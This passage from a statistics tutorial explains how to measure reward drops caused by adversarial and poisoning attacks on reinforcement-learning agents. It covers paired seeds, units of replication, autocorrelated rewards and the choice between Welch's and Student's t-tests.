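| 0.8 | 40 | 1.4 |
| 0 (the same as unpaired runs) | 200 | 3.2 |
| −0.5 | 300 | 3.9 |

At a correlation of 0.8, 20 pairs estimate the drop as precisely as 100 unpaired runs in each condition.

If the correlation is zero, the only disadvantage of pairing is that it leaves fewer degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information for estimating the spread. Eight pairs give 7 degrees of freedom, while eight unpaired runs in each condition give 14. The multiplier for a 95% confidence interval is therefore 2.36 instead of 2.14, which makes the interval about 10% wider. A correlation of roughly 0.2 offsets this. With 20 pairs and zero correlation, the interval is only about 3% wider.

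Pairing makes the estimated change in reward less precise when the attacked and unattacked rewards are negatively correlated. For example, an attack might make the controller overheat the building. In mild weeks, the unattacked controller earns a high reward and the attacked one earns a low reward. In very cold weeks, the unattacked controller earns a low reward, and the extra heat helps the attacked one. Because the same weather moves the two rewards in opposite directions, their differences vary more than they would if the runs used unrelated weeks.

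An experimenter who uses the same seeds for attacked and unattacked runs has to analyse the differences within pairs. If she treats the runs as unrelated when the rewards within pairs are positively correlated, her standard error will be too large and she may miss a real drop. If the correlation is negative, the standard error will be too small and she will report too many false drops.

The reduction in variance from pairing also depends on how similar the two standard deviations are. In the Pong results of He and colleagues, the adversarially trained A3C agent had a standard deviation of 0.40 without an attack and 1.47 with one. At a correlation of 0.8, pairing would cut the variance of the difference from 2.32 to 1.38, a reduction of 41%, compared with 80% if the standard deviations were equal. Even a perfect correlation would cut it by only about half, because most of the variation comes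 from the attacked runs and the unattacked runs vary too little to cancel it.

Here, it seems possible to estimate the gain from pairing without unpaired runs, although Adewunmi and Aickelin write that the only way to measure the gain from common random numbers is to repeat the runs without them. Pairing doesn't change the variance of the attacked runs or of the unattacked runs taken separately, so adding the two variances gives an estimate of how much the difference in reward would have varied without pairing. With eight pairs, this estimate is rough.

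### Loss of synchronisation

Giving an attacked run and an unattacked run the same seed doesn't guarantee that corresponding events use the same random numbers. A random number generator turns the seed into a fixed sequence, and any part of the program that needs a random number takes the next one. If the attack makes one run draw an extra number, every later event in that run uses a different number from its counterpart in the other run.

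In the engineer's simulator, occupants might open a window when a room gets too warm, and the program might draw a random number to set how long the window stays open. If the attack overheats a room, the attacked run draws one more number than the unattacked run. All later weather draws then shift by one place, so the two runs have different weather for the rest of the week.

*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives an example with three random draws from an epidemic model. Without a vaccine, person 1 is infected on the first draw, the second number sets that person's incubation time, and the third determines whether person 2 is infected. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program never draws an incubation time, so the second number determines whether person 2 is infected. Person 2 may therefore be infected in one run and not in the other, even though their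 risk has not changed.

When an attacked run and an unattacked run share a seed, each is still a valid sample from its own condition, so the average reward drop over many pairs remains correct. However, Buffalo and colleagues warn that the covariance between the paired rewards can shrink to zero or even turn negative. If it is negative, sharing a seed increases the variance of the estimated drop.

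They also describe a simple check that uses a placebo vaccine with zero efficacy. The placebo shouldn't change anything in the model, but the program may still draw a random number for each recipient. If the outcomes differ from those without a vaccine, the two runs are using different random numbers for the same events. An experimenter can check an attack in the same way by running the attack code with a perturbation of size zero and comparing the rewards with those of the unattacked run at each step. Any difference means the pairing has failed. A perfect match is weaker evidence that the pairing works, because a real attack will change the agent's actions, and the runs may then start using different random numbers for the same events.

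### Tying each draw to an event

One common fix is to give each type of event its own random number generator, for example one each for the weather, the occupants and the policy. An extra window opening then can't change the weather, but it can still shift all the later draws for the occupants.

Buffalo and colleagues instead make each random number depend on the seed and the name of the event that uses it. A program can do this with a counter-based generator, which computes each number directly from its inputs without tracking a position in a sequence. The weather at hour 37 gets the number for "seed 5, weather, hour 37", however many draws came before it. If a window opens in only one run, that run uses an extra number, but the runs' other random numbers still match. Buffalo and colleagues cite speed tests in which one such generator, Philox, was about half as fast as a standard generator,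 and another, Threefry, was about 5% faster than the standard one.

If the engineer left the hour out of the names, every hour would get the same weather draw. If she included the indoor temperature, the attack would change the name and therefore the weather. Numbering objects in the order they appear causes a similar problem, because one extra arrival in the attacked run would renumber all the later ones.

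Modellers can sometimes reasonably disagree about which events count as the same. Buffalo and colleagues imagine a patient who meets one health worker in the first scenario and a different one, at the same time, in the second. The modeller can tie the random draw for infection to the appointment, which keeps the draw the same, or to the pair of people, which changes it. The first choice assumes the model includes every difference between the workers that affects the risk. The engineer's case is easier because her controller can't affect the weather, so she can generate the whole week's weather before either run starts.

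### Training both agents from one seed

Runs that start from the same training seed can stay related. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) used an economic simulator in which 100 households learn how much to work and save while a government learns how to tax them. In one of two versions, the government could also pay a universal basic income. Sharma trained both versions from each of 22 seeds, making 44 runs for each of three government goals: raising GDP, reducing inequality, or both.

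Across the three goals, the correlation between the two versions was 0.92 to 0.99 for GDP and 0.68 to 0.96 for wealth inequality. The table shows the estimated effects of the basic income for three combinations of goal and outcome. Its measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth.

| Goal | Outcome | Correlation | Paired 95% interval | 95% interval ignoring the pairs |
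|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | Wealth inequality | 0.68 | −0.054 to 0.006 | −0.075 to 0.027 |
| Both | Wealth inequality | 0.96 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Both | GDP per person (hundred thousands) | 0.99 | −3.1 to 1.3 | −23.1 to 21.2 |

Judging by the interval widths, pairing removed about 66%, 95% and 99% of the variance. In the second row, it also changed the conclusion, because only the paired interval excludes zero. Both columns of intervals come from the same runs, so they show how much precision an analyst loses by ignoring the pairs, but they don't test the method against a fresh set of unpaired runs.

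Sharma suggests that training settles into one of a few tax regimes, and that the seed largely determines which one. The results fit this explanation. The difference in GDP between two policies trained from the same seed was typically less than 15% of the difference between policies trained from different seeds. For wealth inequality, it was 50% to 70%.

A poisoning attack may leave little or no correlation between runs that share a seed. The basic income gave the government one more option, while an attacker tries to make the victim learn something quite different, so the poisoned agent could end up very different from the unattacked agent with the same seed. The experimenter can measure the correlation in a few pilot pairs. If it is weak, sharing seeds will have taken her very little extra work.

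### Sharing only the environment's draws

*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) studied runs that share the environment's random draws but not the policy's. In the experiments, a language model with two billion parameters attempted each task eight times and learned from how each attempt compared with the group. The model handled customer requests in a simulated back office, using software tools to look up orders or issue refunds. In one condition, tool calls went wrong 25% of the time. In another, the grader marked 10% of successes as failures.

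In the paired design, all eight attempts had the same schedule of faults or grading errors, while in the independent design each attempt had its own. Sakib tied each fault to the tool, the record it was used on and how often the agent had already made that request, so attempts could share faults even if the agents made their calls in a different order. The attempts could still turn out differently, because one agent might recover from a fault that made another fail.

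Sakib defines the "luck share" as the fraction of the variance in reward that the schedule explains, which is also the correlation between two attempts that share a schedule. To estimate it for tool faults, Sakib used 16 tasks, with eight schedules per task and eight attempts per schedule. The luck share was 0.33 to 0.38 before training and 0.44 to 0.53 afterwards. Sharing a schedule therefore reduced the variance of the difference between two attempts by about a third before training and about half afterwards.

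An early version of the simulator assigned faults by their position in the sequence of calls, and the luck share was only 0.03. Loss of synchronisation would produce such a low share. But Sakib fixed several other defects along with this one, so the keys may not account for the whole increase.

Pairing also reduced the variance of the gradient, which determines how training changes the network. At eight checkpoints from two training runs, the variance was 40% to 63% lower with tool faults and 21% to 30% lower with grading errors.

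The benefit for learning was less clear. Before most of the runs, Sakib had set a criterion that the average success rate over training be at least 0.03 higher with pairing, and higher for each of three seeds. With tool faults, the average gain was 0.037, but one seed did slightly worse with pairing, so the result did not meet the criterion. With grading errors, the gain was 0.003, which was too small to meet it.

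Sakib also gives an example in which pairing makes the gradient noisier. An agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, and only one of them earns a reward. The grader misses 10% of successes, and training compares eight attempts at a time. If all eight share the same grader error instead of having separate ones, the variance of the difference between two rewards falls by 9%, from 0.495 to 0.450. But the variance of the gradient more than doubles, from 0.0026 to 0.0058, because a shared error removes every reward in the group, while separate errors partly average out.

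The reward drop is a difference between two rewards, so pairing attacked and unattacked runs lowers its variance whenever the two rewards are positively correlated. Pairing doesn't necessarily make other quantities from the same runs more precise. For example, reusing one schedule for many runs is an inefficient way to estimate the agents' average reward under attack. At a correlation of 0.35, the average of eight attempts on one schedule is only as precise as the average of about 2.3 independent attempts.

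### Comparing the attack with random noise

A paired comparison can show that the attack lowered reward, but not whether the attack's design mattered, because any disturbance of the sensors might lower reward somewhat. To test the design, the experimenter needs a third condition with random perturbations of the same size at the same number of time steps.

Suppose the engineer's agents earn 0.90 per step without an attack, 0.86 with random noise on their sensors and 0.79 with the attack. Disturbing the sensors at all accounts for 0.04 of the 0.11 drop, and the attack's design accounts for the other 0.07. If random noise had lowered reward to 0.80, the design would have added only 0.01 to the drop. She can run all three conditions with the same agents and seeds, so that both parts of the drop are paired differences.

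If the attacker also chooses when to act, the experimenter has to decide whether to test its choice of perturbation or its timing. She can test the choice of perturbation by applying random noise at the moments the attacker chose, and the timing by applying the attacker's own perturbations at random moments.

*Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari, 2023) tests agents that use a reward machine, a diagram of a task's stages in which the task moves from one stage to the next when the agent receives a label such as "button pressed". The attacks "blind" the agent by hiding some of these labels. Nodari ran separate sessions without an attack, with random noise, and with two families of designed attacks, using 1,000 episodes per agent for each setting. An episode ended after 500 steps if the agent hadn't finished.

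Without an attack, the agents succeeded in 100% of episodes, so any failures in the attacked runs were due to the attack. Pairing couldn't have made the failure rates more precise, because the unattacked results had no variation to cancel. Nodari treats the damage from random noise as the minimum a designed attack should exceed.

| Task and agents | Labels hidden | Share of labels affected | Episodes failed |
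|---|---|---|---|
| Keys World, one agent | At random | 1% | 0.8% |
| | By design | 0.19% | 66.4% |
| Keys World, ten agents trained with extra guidance | At random | 1% | 1.2% |
| | By design | 0.82% | 4.3% |
| | At random | 50% | 63.6% |
| | By design | 58.9% | 17.0% |
| Cookie World, ten agents | At random | 50% | 11.7% |
| | By design | 73.4% | 100% |

The first comparison used only one agent, so its evidence for the designed attack is weaker than it looks. Most of the agents trained the same way had learned to walk into a wall and wait for a random movement to free them, so Nodari discarded all but one. Against ten agents trained with reward shaping, which gives extra rewards for progress, a similar attack beat random noise, but the agents' failure rate was only 4.3%.

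Another designed attack on those ten agents did much less harm than random noise, although it hid more labels. It concealed which empty room the agent was in, and this apparently mattered less to the agents than some of the labels that random noise removed. A 17% failure rate would have looked like a success for the attack if compared only with the unattacked runs.

The Cookie World result is harder to interpret because the attack affected 73% of the labels and random noise affected at most 50%, so some of the extra failures may come from the extra tampering. The attack's higher percentage may also be partly a result of its success. The attack hid the label confirming that the agent had pressed a button, and an agent that never gets this confirmation will probably keep pressing, which creates more labels to hide. Setting the same limit on tampered steps for both conditions in advance would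 make the comparison fairer.

Random controls are just as useful for poisoned training. Sarkar and colleagues compared their trained attacker with one that delivered recent rewards in random order and one that delayed every reward by the same number of steps. All three drove the learner's score close to −21 in Pong, the lowest possible, and close to zero in Breakout. Delaying rewards greatly lowers the score, but we can't tell from these results whether the trained attacker does more harm than random shuffling, because all three attacks brought the scores close to the minimum.

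The trained attack outperformed a random one under harder conditions. It did noticeably more damage when the attacker had to keep the rewards in order. It was also much better at teaching the learner to stand still in states the attacker chose, a result there is no particular reason to expect from random shuffling. If random noise alone pushes reward to its minimum, the experimenter should weaken both the noise and the attack until a difference between their effects could be measured.

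## Which observations are independent

Suppose the engineer can train only five agents. She runs each agent through 100 simulated episodes with the attack and the same 100 without it, using new seeds for each agent. Every episode lasts 200 steps, so she has 5 agents, 500 paired differences and 100,000 time steps at which she could compare rewards. Her standard error depends on which of these numbers she treats as the sample size.

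*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) describes the same problem in network research. A student simulates a million packets in one run and calculates a standard error as if they were a million independent observations. But all the packets passed through one network with one seed, so the student has only one observation of how such networks perform. Krishnamachari warns that this mistake, called pseudoreplication, can make confidence intervals wrong by more than a factor of ten.

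The unit of replication is the thing the experimenter independently repeated, and the number of units is the sample size of the test. In an attack experiment, the unit can be a trained victim, a trained attacker, an episode or a stretch of time.

### Matching the sample size to the claim

| Claim | What the experimenter has to repeat |
|---|---|
| This agent loses reward to this attacker | Episodes |
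| Agents trained this way lose reward to this attacker | The victim's training |
| Attackers trained this way lower this agent's reward | The attacker's training |
| Attackers trained this way lower the reward of agents trained this way | Both kinds of training |
| This agent loses reward during one long run | Stretches of time long enough to be nearly independent |

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an agent to a single rat in a maze, and the training algorithm, with its settings fixed, to the rat's subspecies. A hundred runs by one rat would give a good estimate of that rat's speed, but not necessarily of the subspecies' speed, because the rat might be unusually lazy.

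A claim about one agent can still be useful. A company with one controller installed in its building needs to know whether that controller is vulnerable, and 100 episodes give it a sample of 100. But those episodes count as only one observation for the broader claim that an attack works against the algorithm used to train the agent.

Results can be significant for every individual agent without supporting a claim about agents in general. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a policy three times with a reward for accuracy and measured its "behavioral dependence" against control perturbations. All three estimates were significant, but they were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Their mean is 0.029 with a standard error of 0.053, so together the runs give almost no evidence of an average effect.

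If the claim covers many tasks, the experiment needs to include several tasks, because training more agents on one task would not reduce the uncertainty about other tasks. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) compares versions of a widely used training algorithm. On tasks with continuous actions, differences between tasks accounted for about 75% of the variance in performance for versions that learn from one step at a time, and 24% to 45% for versions that learn from several steps at a time.

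### Many episodes from a few agents

Each agent has its own true reward drop, which is what the engineer would measure if she ran that agent forever. Let σ_agent be the standard deviation of these true drops across agents. Within one agent, the paired differences vary from episode to episode with standard deviation σ_episode. For A agents with E episodes each, the variance of the overall mean is

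Var(mean) = σ_agent² / A + σ_episode² / (A × E).

The chance differences between agents average out over A agents, while those between episodes average out over all A × E episodes.

Suppose the engineer measures the drop in return, with σ_agent = 8 and σ_episode = 20. Her episodes all last 200 steps, so this is 200 times the drop in average reward. With five agents and 100 episodes each, the variance of the mean drop is 64/5 + 400/500 = 12.8 + 0.8 = 13.6, so the standard error is 3.7. If she treated all 500 differences as independent, she would calculate a standard error of √(464/500) = 0.96.

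Because the standard error is almost four times too small, a nominal 5% test would report a difference about 61% of the time when the attack has no average effect on agents trained this way. Her 500 episodes give only about as much information as 34 independent ones, because 464/34 is about 13.6.

| Agents | Episodes per agent | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 4.6 |
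| 5 | 100 | 500 | 3.7 |
| 5 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.6 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 1.4 |

Running more episodes with the same five agents could never bring the standard error below 3.6. Spreading the same 500 episodes over 20 agents would almost halve it, but she would have to train 15 more agents.

If training one agent takes as much computation as running c pairs of episodes, the standard error for a fixed amount of computation is smallest when each agent gets (σ_episode / σ_agent) × √c pairs. With c = 400 and σ_episode / σ_agent = 2.5, that is 2.5 × 20 = 50 pairs per agent. Any further computation should go to more agents.

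### When the attacker also learns

Suppose the average drop that learned attackers cause varies between their training seeds with a standard deviation of 6.

If the engineer trains one attacker and uses it against all five agents, the attacker's strength affects every drop in the same direction. For a claim about attackers trained this way, the variance is 64/5 + 36/1 + 400/500 = 49.6 and the standard error is 7.0. But the five drops don't vary any more than before, so the standard error she calculates from them will still be about 3.7. This is correct for a claim about this attacker, but about half the correct value for the broader claim.

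If she trains a separate attacker for each agent, the variance is (64 + 36)/5 + 0.8 = 20.8 and the standard error is 4.6. The five drops then vary with both the agent and the attacker, so an ordinary test on them supports the broader claim. Testing all five attackers against all five agents, with the same total number of episodes, would improve precision only if some attackers do unusually well against particular agents.

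*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) uses a similar calculation for agents tested on the same set of maps. For a claim about those maps, differences in difficulty that affect all agents equally don't matter. For a claim about new maps, the variance of the mean score gains a term equal to the variance between maps divided by the number of maps, and training more agents doesn't reduce it. The same applies if the engineer tests all her agents on the same 100 weeks of weather and makes a claim about other weeks.

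If researchers train ten attackers and keep the strongest, their result is about the best of ten. To measure how much that result varies, they would have to repeat the whole procedure, including the selection. They should also measure the chosen attacker's effect on new episodes, because it may have looked strongest partly by luck.

### Testing the agent means

The simplest valid analysis is to average the paired differences within each agent and run the test on those averages. Krishnamachari recommends starting with this analysis for nested data. Suppose the five agents have average drops of −6, 0, 2, 9 and 15. The mean is 4, the standard deviation is 8.2 and the standard error is 8.2/√5 = 3.6. A two-sided t-test gives p = 0.33, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −6 to 14.

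A test that treated all 500 episodes as independent would give a p-value below 0.0001. The engineer can conclude that these five agents lost reward on average, because the standard error for that claim is only 20/√500 = 0.9. She can't extend that conclusion to other agents trained the same way, because one of the five gained reward, another lost none, and five more might have a very different average change.

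A mixed-effects model analyses all 500 differences at once. It represents each difference as

D = μ + a + e,

where μ is the average drop over all agents she could have trained, a is the agent's deviation from that average, and e is the episode's deviation from the agent's own average. The software estimates μ and the variances of a and e together. If every agent has the same number of episodes, the model normally gives the same estimate and standard error as the agent means, so it adds nothing to the test.

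A mixed-effects model is more useful when agents have unequal numbers of episodes. Suppose the standard deviation is 8 between agents and 20 between episodes of the same agent. The average of an agent with 4 episodes then has a variance of 64 + 100 = 164, and that of an agent with 400 episodes has a variance of 64 + 1 = 65, so the model gives the second agent more weight. The model can also handle experiments in which several attackers each face several victims, where there is no single set of independent averages to test.

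With few agents, the model's results can be unreliable:

- Five agents give a poor estimate of the variance between agents. If the observed standard deviation is 8, the 95% confidence interval for the true one runs from about 5 to 23.
- The software sometimes estimates the variance between agents as zero, and then it treats all episodes as independent. If the five agents had only five episodes each, this would happen about 30% of the time, even though the true standard deviation is 8.
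- Some programs compare the result with a normal distribution. For five agents, the multiplier for a 95% interval would then be 1.96 instead of 2.78, and the false positive rate would be about 12%. The Satterthwaite and Kenward–Roger corrections reduce this problem by adjusting the degrees of freedom.

With fewer than about ten agents, the engineer should test the agent means unless her design requires a mixed model, in which case she should use one of these corrections.

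### How much results vary between training seeds

The case for training many agents depends on how much σ_agent adds to the variance. Early studies found that this contribution could be very large. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten agents to run in the HalfCheetah simulation with identical settings and different seeds. They split them into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from two different algorithms. They reported t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016 for the difference between the groups.

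That p-value is hard to interpret because it comes from t-tests averaged over all of training, and a group that is ahead at one point will usually be ahead at the next. Even a valid test would find a significant difference in 5% of random splits, regardless of how much the seeds matter. The size of the gap between the two groups is better evidence than the p-value. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) found similar gaps with a second algorithm, and noted that several known codebases included tools to search for the best seed.

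Researchers rarely trained enough agents to detect this. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

#### Rare failures

Patterson and colleagues show that a small sample of agents can miss the most important variation. They trained DQN agents on PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task, and about 5% did very badly. The probability that ten agents include no such failure is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so most experiments with ten agents would overestimate the average reward and underestimate the spread of rewards. In this task, about 20 agents were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate average. Patterson and colleagues conclude that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim, and that even 30 can be too few if the distribution is very skewed.

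This is important for poisoned training, where the harm might be a few more failures. If an attack raised the failure rate from 5% to 20%, five poisoned agents would still have a 33% chance of including no failures. Some researchers report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs. This would remove most or all of the failures and could hide the attack's effect entirely.

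Patterson and colleagues also repeated a well-known experiment with the soft actor-critic algorithm, using 30 seeds instead of the original five. Their average return was lower than the published one until they added a period of random exploration that was in the original code but not in the paper. The average then matched closely, but their returns still varied more than the published ones. When they kept only the best 5 of their 30 seeds, the results came closer to the published ones. This shows how much selecting seeds could change a result, though it doesn't show that the original researchers did so.

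#### Variation within one agent

Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, measured variation between training seeds and between episodes in Atari games. They trained ten agents for each combination of three algorithms and five games, and had each agent play 100 episodes. For one combination, all ten agents had similar score distributions, so with only a few episodes from each, variation between episodes could have looked like a difference between seeds. In Space Invaders, the scores pooled across agents had two peaks. In Q\*bert, the scores of individual agents trained with one of the algorithms had two peaks, and these agents rarely got their average score.

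An experimenter can find out whether rewards vary mostly within agents or between them by running each agent for many episodes. If most of the variation is within agents, more episodes will help.

#### Recent evidence

Reveron-Fonseca trained 30 pairs of agents, each pair having one agent with a memory and one without, and tested each agent several times on the same maps. About ten pairs would be enough to detect a gap of 10 percentage points in the final success rate. But when each agent was simply judged to have learned the task or not, 76% of the variance came from chance in the evaluation, and detecting the same gap would take about a hundred pairs. An attack paper that counts how many agents an attack "broke", instead of averaging their rewards, could have the same problem.

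*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained every algorithm with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The typical 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three agents happened to perform alike. An experimenter who stopped at three could not have told from those results that the interval was too narrow. On the hardest tasks, the interval was still about ±30% with 20 seeds because some agents failed to learn.

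*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, stresses that the standard deviation used to calculate how many seeds are needed must be the one between independently trained runs. Its measured value is about 5 percentage points, so reliably detecting a 2-point gain takes 99 seeds per condition.

Other studies found less variation between seeds. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) tested agents that learned to reach goals from stored data and describes the seed variance as small, averaging between 0.0025 and 0.0043 on each task, on a success scale from 0 to 1. The corresponding standard deviation is 5 to 7 percentage points. That is small compared with the differences the paper studied, but it could still hide the effect of an attack that lowers success by 3 points.

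In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), which trained a robot arm to imitate demonstrations, the effect of the training seed depended on the type of policy. For one type, agents trained from different seeds on the same number of demonstrations differed no more than expected by chance. For another, the seed affected whether the arm started moving at all.

Changing the training seed doesn't always capture most of the variation from retraining. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) used three independently collected sets of training data and trained with eight seeds on each. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, and retesting the same agent always gave the same result. Most of the variance came from the choice of training set and from differences between runs that neither the seed nor the training set explained. If an experimenter poisons one stored dataset and trains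 twenty agents on it, all twenty share one draw of data, so the experimenter should be cautious about extending the results to other datasets.

Variation between seeds depends so much on the task and algorithm that an experimenter can't estimate it from other papers. Krishnamachari suggests at least ten seeds and considers thirty comfortable. Many security researchers use far fewer. *SoK* (2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity. It found that 38 didn't discuss multiple training runs, and judged that 44 didn't address variance adequately.

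### Correlated rewards within one run

An experimenter with many episodes can average the rewards within each one and ignore the correlation between time steps. If she has only one long run of a continuing task, she has to estimate the uncertainty from the individual steps, whose rewards are usually correlated.

Let σ² be the variance of the reward at a single step and ρ(k) the correlation between rewards k steps apart. The variance of the average over n steps is

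Var(average) = (σ² / n) × [1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k/n) × ρ(k)],

where the sum runs from k = 1 to n − 1. If the rewards are independent, the bracket equals 1 and the variance is the usual σ²/n. The effective sample size is n divided by the bracket, which is the number of independent rewards that would give an equally precise average.

In the simplest model, called first-order autocorrelation, the correlation shrinks by a constant factor with every step. If it is 0.9 between neighbouring steps, it is 0.81 two steps apart and 0.35 ten steps apart. The bracket is then 18.8 for a run of 1,000 steps, so the run's average reward is about as precise as an average of 53 independent rewards. The last column of the table shows the false positive rate of a nominal 5% test that treats every step as independent.

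| Correlation between neighbouring steps | Effective sample size of 1,000 steps | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 334 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 53 | 65% |
| 0.99 | 6 | 89% |

If the engineer can simulate the same long run with and without the attack, she should subtract the attacked reward from the unattacked one at each step and apply the methods below to the differences. The autocorrelation of the differences is then the one that matters. It may be weaker than the autocorrelation of the rewards, because both runs have the same weather and its effects partly cancel out, or it may be stronger if the attack has a lot of carryover.

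#### Batch means

The method of batch means turns one long run into a small number of nearly independent averages:

1. Divide the n differences into consecutive batches of equal length.
2. Average the differences within each batch.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of the batch averages and divide it by the square root of the number of batches. This is the standard error.
4. Run a t-test on the batch averages, with one fewer degree of freedom than there are batches.

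As with block length in a switchback, longer batches are closer to independent but leave fewer averages from which to estimate the spread. The table shows approximate results for 1,000 steps with an autocorrelation of 0.9.

| Batch length | Number of batches | Estimated standard error as a share of the true one | Multiplier for a 95% interval | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 23% | 1.96 | 65% |
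| 20 | 50 | 76% | 2.01 | 13% |
| 50 | 20 | 90% | 2.09 | 7.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% | 2.26 | 6% |
| 200 | 5 | 98% | 2.78 | 5.4% |

Batches of 100 are a good choice here. Batches of 200 would lower the false positive rate slightly, but the larger multiplier would make real drops harder to detect.

The engineer can choose the batch length by using a pilot run to estimate how many steps give as much information as one independent observation. In this example it's about 19, and each batch should be at least five times as long. She can also check the correlation between neighbouring batch averages, which would be about 0.31 with batches of 20 steps and 0.05 with batches of 100. Ten batches are too few to estimate this correlation reliably, so it's better to calculate it from a longer pilot run.

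#### Block bootstrap

An ordinary bootstrap draws observations at random from the data, with replacement, to imitate repeating the experiment. If the engineer drew single steps, she would destroy the correlation between them and get the same overconfident result as before. The block bootstrap draws whole stretches of the run instead:

1. Choose a block length, such as 50 steps.
2. List every block of that length, including overlapping ones. The first covers steps 1 to 50, the next covers steps 2 to 51, and so on.
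3. Draw 20 blocks at random with replacement and join them to make a new series of 1,000 steps.
4. Calculate its average.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages gives a 95% confidence interval.

Blocks preserve the correlation inside them but break it wherever two are joined. The interval will be too narrow if the blocks are too short, while the estimated variance becomes erratic if they are too long, because there are too few distinct blocks. The block length that minimises the mean squared error of the estimated variance is proportional to the cube root of the run's length, so a run eight times as long needs blocks twice as long. For a run of 1,000 steps with an autocorrelation of 0.9, this length is about 51 steps.

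Even at that length, the false positive rate would be roughly 9%, partly because the percentile interval has no equivalent of the t-test's larger multiplier. Batch means are therefore usually safer for testing average reward in a short run. The block bootstrap is more useful for other quantities, such as the median or the worst 5% of rewards. An experimenter with several independent runs should resample whole runs.

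#### Autocorrelation-robust standard errors

The experimenter can also estimate the correlations directly and put them into the variance formula. She can't use all of them, because the estimates at long distances come from few pairs of steps and are mostly noise. The Newey–West estimator, a common choice, uses only the first L and gives less weight to the more distant ones:

1. Calculate the variance of the differences, c(0), and the covariance between differences k steps apart, c(k), for k from 1 to L.
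2. Multiply each c(k) by 1 − k/(L + 1).
3. Add up the results, double the sum, and add c(0).
4. Divide by n and take the square root to get the standard error.

Choosing L has the same effect as choosing the block length. Setting L = 49 gives almost the same variance estimate as a block bootstrap with blocks of 50. A default value of L can be too small. One common rule sets L to 4 × (n/100)^(2/9), rounded down, which is 6 for a run of 1,000 steps, however strong the autocorrelation is. With an autocorrelation of 0.9, the estimated standard error would then be only about 55% of its true value, and the false positive rate would be about 29%.

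This method works within a regression, so if the engineer can't run the same weather twice, she can include outdoor temperature as a variable and still get a standard error that allows for the remaining correlation.

#### When one run is not enough

No batch length will help if the run is too short. With an autocorrelation of 0.99, a test on ten batches of 100 steps would still give a false positive about a fifth of the time. Both the run and the batches would have to be about ten times longer to lower that rate to about 6%.

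All of these methods also assume that the differences keep the same average and the same pattern of correlation throughout the run. Like switchbacks, they therefore don't work for a victim that is still learning or a robot that falls and never gets up. They also can't account for an event that didn't happen during the run. If a yearly cold spell makes the attack dangerous, a run that covers one mild month will give a narrow confidence interval around the wrong value.

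## Choosing a test for the reward drop

The engineer now has an average reward for each agent with the attack and without it. Suppose these are the results behind the averages of about 0.90 and 0.79 that she started with:

| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Attacked | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
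| Reward drop | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The mean drop is 0.1125, but the median is only 0.025, because the rewards of two agents collapsed and those of the other six barely changed. Common tests give two-sided p-values from 0.008 to 0.28 for these numbers. The tests have different null hypotheses, and some don't account for the same agents having produced both rows.

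An attack often changes the shape of the reward distribution as well as its average. Here, the standard deviation across agents rises from 0.04 to 0.14, and the attacked rewards split into two groups. Sasnauskas and colleagues report a more extreme case in their poisoning experiments, which measured cumulative regret, the reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best action. For Thompson sampling, a standard method of choosing between options with unknown rewards, the regret was 9.1 ± 0.7 without an attack and 104.2 ± 26.7 under an attacker that adapted to its victim. Both figures come from ten replications, so the spread grew almost 40-fold. An attacker that didn't adapt caused nearly as much regret, 94.3 ± 4.8, with far less variation.

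### The two t-tests

Welch's t-test compares two independent groups. If n₀ unattacked runs have mean reward M₀ and standard deviation s₀, and n₁ attacked runs have mean M₁ and standard deviation s₁, the statistic is

t = (M₀ − M₁) / √(v₀ + v₁), where v₀ = s₀² / n₀ and v₁ = s₁² / n₁.

The null hypothesis is that the two expected rewards are equal. The p-value comes from a t distribution with (v₀ + v₁)² / [v₀² / (n₀ − 1) + v₁² / (n₁ − 1)] degrees of freedom. For the eight agents, t is 0.1125 / 0.0507 = 2.22 with 8.3 degrees of freedom, so p = 0.056.

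Student's version assumes that both groups have the same variance. With equal group sizes it gives the same t, but with 14 degrees of freedom, so p = 0.043. An experimenter who wrongly assumed that the attack left the spread unchanged would call this result significant. The mistake is worse with unequal group sizes. If she had 20 unattacked runs and only 5 attacked ones, and the attack tripled the standard deviation, Student's test would give a false positive about a quarter of the time, because its estimate of the spread gives most of the weight to the more stable, unattacked runs.

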